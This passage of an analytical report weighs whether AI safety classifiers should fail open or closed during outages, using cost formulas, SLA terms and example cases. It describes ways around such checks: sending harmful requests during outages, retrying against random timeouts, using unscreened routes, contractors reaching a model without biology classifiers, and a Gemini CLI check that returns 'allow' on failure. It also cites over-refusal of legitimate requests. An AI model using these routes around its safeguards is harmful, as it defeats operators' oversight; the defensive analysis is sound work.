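| 15% | 15.1% | 15.9% | 23.5% |
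| 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 10.1% |

With a classifier that misses only 0.1% of harmful requests, leaving 1% unscreened makes the total 11 times worse.

The formula uses the unscreened share of *harmful* requests, which attackers can raise by sending more of their requests during outages. If they send a tenth of them then, the classifier that blocks 99% in tests blocks only about 89% overall.

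Random failures also help a persistent attacker. A classifier usually returns the same result for the same message, so resending a blocked message rarely works. But if 1% of checks time out at random and the service fails open, each attempt has a 1% chance of going through unscreened. After 69 attempts, there is about a 50% chance that at least one has gone through unscreened. Suspending accounts after a few blocked messages would prevent most of this.

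The average share of traffic that goes unscreened can look small even when one route to the model has no classifier at all. If one of 20 equally busy routes has no check, only 5% of traffic is unscreened, but anyone who finds that route can use it to avoid the classifier every time. A safety case therefore needs a limit on unscreened traffic for each route, including internal and contractor platforms.

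If the service fails closed, the share of text that goes unscreened should be zero, and the classifier's uptime no longer affects the safety argument. The argument then depends on the blocking code working on every route and on the check never returning "allowed" for text it has only partly processed. Accuracy tests don't show whether these conditions hold, so the developer has to break the check on purpose and record what happens.

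IEC 61508 sets numerical limits on how often industrial safeguards may fail, but the code of practice has no equivalent for AI filters. A developer could set its own limit, such as no more than 0.1% of requests unscreened on any route in a day, and state that its safety justification would no longer hold if the limit were exceeded. The developer would then have to update its report to the AI Office whenever it exceeded the limit, even if nobody had been harmed.

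## How should severity of harm and service commitments decide the default?

An operator can choose between failing open and failing closed by estimating what each would cost while the check is down. Four quantities are enough for a rough estimate:

- *q*, the share of requests during the failure that are harmful
- *m*, the share of those harmful requests that only this check would have stopped
- *H*, the harm done when one of them gets through
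- *L*, the loss from refusing one legitimate request

If the service fails open, the expected harm per request is *qmH*. If it fails closed, it refuses every legitimate request, so the expected loss per request is (1 − *q*)*L*. Failing closed is therefore better when:

qmH > (1 − q)L

Dividing both sides by *qmL* shows how many times larger than *L* the harm has to be:

H/L > (1 − q)/(qm)

If one request in 1,000 is harmful and *m* is 0.5, *H* has to be about 2,000 times *L*. If an attacker times the failure so that half the requests are harmful, *H* only has to be twice *L*.

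| Harmful share of requests (q) | Ratio needed if m = 0.1 | If m = 0.5 | If m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 990 | 198 | 99 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 1 |

*L* is close to zero for one random refusal, because the user can try again, but much higher in an outage. The same check can therefore reasonably fail closed on isolated timeouts and fail open in a long outage.

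### Irreversible actions, data leaks and profanity

The dollar figures and harmful shares in this table are invented, but they show how the rule works.

| Unchecked request | q | m | H | L | H/L | Ratio needed | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to a new card | 2% | 0.5 | $200 | $1 | 200 | 98 | Closed |
| Agent's command to delete a database | 0.1% | 0.5 | $100,000 | $5 | 20,000 | 1,998 | Closed |
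| Prompt that may contain a live password | 1% | 1 | $500 | $1 | 500 | 99 | Closed |
| Reply that may repeat the user's own phone number | 5% | 1 | $0.10 | $0.10 | 1 | 19 | Open |
| Reply that may contain profanity | 1% | 0.5 | $1 | $0.10 | 10 | 198 | Open |

For refunds, *L* is only a dollar because the shop can hold the request for an hour instead of rejecting it. If holding it cost $3, the ratio would fall to 67 and the shop should fail open. But the rule treats each refund separately, and someone who gets one fraudulent refund will probably ask for more. *Build vs Buy for Guardrails*, a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, recommends failing closed on workflows that can issue refunds or send emails, because one missed jailbreak could lead to a six-figure loss. A cap on total refunds would limit that loss even while the check is down.

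Two sources disagree about whether protections for personal data should fail open or closed. Park and colleagues designed PolicyGuard to fail closed because a leak is irreversible. According to tianpan.co, a filter that removes personal details from replies can probably fail open, with a log entry and a later retry, because a few minutes of missed redactions would be recoverable.

PolicyGuard and the redaction filter guard against different leaks, so the default should depend on whose data it is and who will see it. PolicyGuard stops passwords and business secrets from leaving the company. No later safeguard can stop a password that has already gone out, so *m* is close to 1. A redaction filter may only be hiding a customer's own details from that customer. But if the reply could contain another customer's medical record, a later retry can clean up the stored copy but can't undo the disclosure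 to someone who has already read it.

Profanity filters and filters that keep an assistant on topic should usually fail open. If a shop's AI assistant writes a poem about cats during an outage, the shop loses a little computing time. The profanity filter on a children's tutor is an exception, because *H* is much higher there.

### Help with mass-casualty weapons

*H* is hard to estimate for weapons, but *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives an estimate for one scenario. In it, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan attacks. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued in the paper at about $100 billion.

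Suppose all of this extra risk came from one unscreened service with 10 million requests a day. The expected harm would average about $27 per request over a year. With *m* at 0.5, failing open would cost about $14 per request, far more than the loss from refusing an ordinary chat. But if the service accounted for only 1% of the risk, failing open would cost about 14 cents per request, and it would be much less clear which default is better.

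Estimates of the risk itself also vary. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. That increase amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year, a tenth of the other study's figure, although the two studies assume different capabilities.

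The choice is clearer if the operator refuses fewer requests. Suppose a simple keyword list can pick out the 1% of requests that mention biology or chemistry, and these include nearly all the dangerous ones. Failing closed on only that 1% prevents nearly as much harm as failing closed on every request, with a hundredth of the refusals. Even if the service accounts for only 1% of the risk, each refusal now prevents about $14 of expected harm, so failing closed is clearly better. However, people with bad intentions can avoid the keywords.

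### Conversations about self-harm

The basic rule assumes that refusing a harmful request costs nothing. That's wrong for self-harm, because the person most at risk from a bad answer may also be the person most at risk from a refusal. If *S* is the harm from refusing someone in danger, failing closed costs (1 − *q*)*L* + *qS*, and it is better only when:

q(mH − S) > (1 − q)L

If *S* is at least *mH*, the left side is zero or negative, so a plain refusal is never the better choice, no matter how many users are in danger. With *m* at 0.5, this is true whenever a refusal does at least half as much harm as a bad answer.

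A prewritten message with a crisis line reduces *S*, which can make it reasonable to withhold the model's unchecked reply. The emergency actions in Chepuri and Srivastava's robot design serve a similar purpose.

### Why one service needs several defaults

The shop's assistant might answer questions, issue refunds and occasionally talk to someone in distress, so no single default suits all its work. Anthropic already sets its safeguards separately for each model and policy category, according to its *Refusals and fallback*.

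*m* also differs between categories. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark of safety classifiers, found that their performance varies widely across types of risk. If a classifier misses most violations in some category, losing it for an hour changes little, so the case for failing closed is weaker there. Other safeguards also reduce *m*. For example, Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons, so some of those requests would fail even without a classifier.

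User groups can also need different defaults. Suppose *H* is 1,000 times *L* and *m* is 0.5. If 1% of requests from new, anonymous accounts are harmful, failing closed is justified when *H*/*L* is above 198, so the service should fail closed for them. If only 0.01% of requests from long-standing customers are harmful, the threshold rises to about 20,000, so the service should fail open for them. The risk is that someone who steals a long-standing customer's account would get the more lenient default.

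Separate defaults are easier to set for actions than for text. The software can detect that an agent has called the refund tool even when every classifier is down, but it may not be able to detect that a message is about weapons if the classifier for that topic has failed. If one classifier covers ten categories, its failure removes all ten checks. The operator must then sort messages by a cruder method, such as keywords, or pick one default for all of them.

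### Does a safety refusal count as downtime?

A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contractual promise about availability or speed. Whether a refusal breaks that promise depends mostly on the status code the service returns.

| Service | Promised uptime | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models | 99.9% | Requests that return an error code, such as one in the 5xx range |
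| Microsoft Copilot Studio | 99.9% | Messages that get no response because of a system error |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | At least five minutes in which more than 5% of valid requests return a 5xx error |
| Amazon Bedrock | 99.9% | Requests that return a 500 error |

These terms come from Microsoft's December 2025 agreement, Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023).

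Most safety refusals don't count as downtime under these terms. When a Bedrock guardrail blocks a prompt, AWS returns a message that the customer wrote in advance rather than a 500 error. Azure's 400 error for a blocked prompt is arguably "an indication that an operation has failed", but Microsoft excludes problems caused by faulty input or breaches of its usage policies. A Copilot Studio agent that answered every message with "I can't help right now" would probably record no downtime.

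Google's 5% threshold also excludes lower failure rates, however long they last. If a broken check caused 4% of requests to fail all month, a service with 10 million requests a day would refuse 400,000 of them daily with no official downtime.

The February 2026 outage of Google's safety filter would not, by itself, have earned customers any credit under the June terms. It lasted 118 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026), and a 99.5% target allows about 202 minutes of downtime in a 28-day month. Many customers also received 429 errors, which are outside the 5xx range.

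Smaller customers may have no availability promise to rely on. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes availability on the standard tier as best-effort and the priority tier as open only to organizations with an existing capacity commitment. In the forum thread *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, an OpenAI employee says that a speed guarantee depends on the contract and is typically limited to larger customers. *SLA & Service Availability*, from the reseller CometAPI, sets a 99.9% uptime target for CometAPI's own gateway but excludes failures at the companies whose models it sells.

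### Who pays for a refusal?

Providers charge for refusals differently. If a Bedrock guardrail blocks a prompt, the customer pays for the check but not for the model, according to Karini AI's *Guardrail Cost Dashboards*. When Anthropic's classifier refuses a request before the model has written anything, the customer pays for a refusal in the biology category but not in cybersecurity. Anthropic charges in categories where it measures few false positives, partly to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If the refusal comes partway through a reply, the customer pays for the text already written.

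A user on Google's developer forum reports in *Issue* that Google charges for the safety refusals Gemini 3.1 Pro writes out, while the previous version blocked such requests without charge. This is one person's account, but it illustrates why a contract should cover refusals explicitly.

These charges are for requests that a check flagged as harmful. Charging for a refusal caused by a broken check would be harder to defend, because the customer did nothing wrong and didn't get what they requested.

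Service credits cover very little of what a customer can lose in an outage. Microsoft, Google and AWS each make credits the customer's only remedy for a missed uptime target, and Microsoft expressly excludes lost revenue. A 10% credit on a $50,000 monthly bill is $5,000, even if the customer lost ten times that in sales. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* calls SLAs "engineering signals" and warns customers not to treat them as guarantees.

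### Spending an error budget on refusals

An error budget is the amount of failure that an availability target allows. A service with 10 million requests a day and a 99.9% target can fail 300,000 requests in a 30-day month. If its safety check fails closed for everyone, the service refuses about 417,000 requests during a one-hour outage of the check, which exceeds the month's budget.

If only 5% of requests, such as refunds and questions about biology, need to fail closed, the service refuses about 21,000 requests during an hour's outage. The budget could then cover 14 such hours a month. Separate defaults can therefore let a service fail closed where the harm is severe and still keep its availability promise. tianpan.co advises subtracting the guardrail's share when setting the service's overall target, so that customers aren't promised more availability than the guardrail allows.

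Credits can also distort the decision. Suppose an operator earns $1 million a month and owes customers a 10% credit if it misses its target. If a one-hour outage would cause the miss, the $100,000 credit adds 24 cents to the loss from each of the 417,000 refusals. If the operator had already missed the target, the same refusals might add nothing. The operator is therefore most tempted to fail open when the budget is nearly gone, although the harm from an unscreened request is the same all month. For severe harms, the operator should decide in advance not to change the default when the budget runs out.

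### What a customer contract should specify

Microsoft compensates customers of some of its email services for both missed viruses and false alarms. It owes a 25% credit if a known virus gets past the filter and causes an infection. It also owes 25% if the filter wrongly marks more than one email in 250,000 as spam, and the full fee if it wrongly marks more than one in 100. An AI provider could offer similar credits with looser limits, since Llama Guard's 9% false-alarm rate is far above Microsoft's limits.

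The email terms have one serious gap. A virus qualifies for the credit only if the filter scanned it, so a message that went through unscanned in an outage would earn nothing. A contract for the shop's assistant could close that gap:

> If the safety check returns no verdict, the assistant will hold refunds and account changes and keep answering other questions. Held requests count against the 99.9% availability target, and the customer pays nothing for them. If more than 0.1% of messages in a day go through unscreened, the provider will report the number within 24 hours and credit 10% of the monthly fee.

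The service should also give these refusals their own code. Google and AWS both require customers to submit logs with a claim, and a customer can't prove that a check was broken if its log records only an ordinary safety refusal.

### Blocking by default, serving by default, or choosing each time

The best argument for blocking by default is that the operator doesn't know *q* when the failure begins. tianpan.co notes that guardrail failures tend to coincide with unusual traffic, which often coincides with abuse. The policy can also affect *q*, because attackers who learn that a service fails open have a reason to break its check, while breaking one that fails closed gains them only disruption. Schwarz therefore designed Countermind to reject requests when a component fails, putting security ahead of 100% availability. Penserai's gateway also fails closed by default, and gives "LLM guardrail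 unavailable" as the reason.

The argument for serving by default is that most failures are accidents, most requests are harmless and other safeguards are usually still working. In the one-hour outage, a service that fails closed refuses about 417,000 people to stop 42 harmful requests, some of which the model would have refused anyway. *BACGUARD* (2026), a tool that blocks unauthorized access to web applications, also has a basic mode that allows requests to routes it cannot identify, so that it doesn't break harmless parts of an application. Operators can choose to block these requests instead and accept some false alarms until the tool has mapped the application.

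Nakrani adds that missed harms lead to formal reviews, while wrongly refused customers leave without saying anything. If so, operators will tend to underestimate *L* and tighten their filters after every incident. Nakrani gives an illustration, not a measured case, of a product that ends up refusing a third of legitimate requests and is still open to attack.

tianpan.co makes the case for choosing separately for each check, according to the worst harm it guards against, and recording the reason in the code. This can follow the security argument for a refund and the reliability argument for a swear word. Its weakness is complexity, because 20 checks with separate settings give staff 20 chances to make a mistake, and some of those mistakes will stay hidden until an outage.

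Choosing separately is still the best of the three for most assistants, as long as there are only a few defaults. An operator could have one rule for actions, a second for the most dangerous subjects and a third for everything else. Blocking by default makes more sense for an internal agent with wide access and few users, because *H* is high for nearly every action and a delay affects few people.

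### Testing the estimates

An operator who doesn't know *q* can calculate how high it must be to justify failing closed. This break-even share is L/(mH + L). For the profanity filter it is about 17%, so failing open is justified unless at least one reply in six would contain profanity. For the database it is about 0.01%, or one command in 10,000, and few operators could be confident that the real share is lower.

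Past failures give some evidence about *q*. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for 11 months without classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic reviewed about 133 million exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. If there was none, the rate was probably below one in 44 million. But contractors may differ from the public, and they may not have known that the classifiers were off. The Next Web also reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

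Some people will object to putting a price on mass deaths. An operator can instead set a fixed limit, such as no unscreened requests about biological weapons, and find the least disruptive way to meet it. This avoids false precision but is hard to apply consistently. An operator that accepts a classifier with a 1% miss rate when it is working normally has already accepted some risk, so it can't justify a long shutdown by claiming that no risk is acceptable.

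Estimates of *m* can be badly wrong when safeguards fail together. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of code in AI agents, gives an example from Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An optional policy check uses a model to decide whether a proposed tool call is allowed. If the request to the model fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the check returns an ordinary "allow". Two later guards would block the call if the check raised an error, but in these cases it doesn't raise one. Someone counting three safeguards might put *m* at 0.1, when for this failure it is close to 1. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, that mistake raises the estimate of the ratio needed from about 1,000 to about 10,000.

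Whoever estimates *L* may also have an incentive to misjudge it. A sales team sees lost customers and service credits, while much of *H* may fall on people outside the contract, such as fraud victims. A security team has the opposite incentive, because it gets blamed for a breach but seldom for a lost sale. It helps to have different people estimate *H* and *L* before any outage, then check how far off the estimates could be without changing the decision. In the database example, *L* could be ten times higher and the agent should still fail closed. In the refund example, doubling *L* brings the decision almost to break-even, so the two teams should focus their discussion on those estimates.
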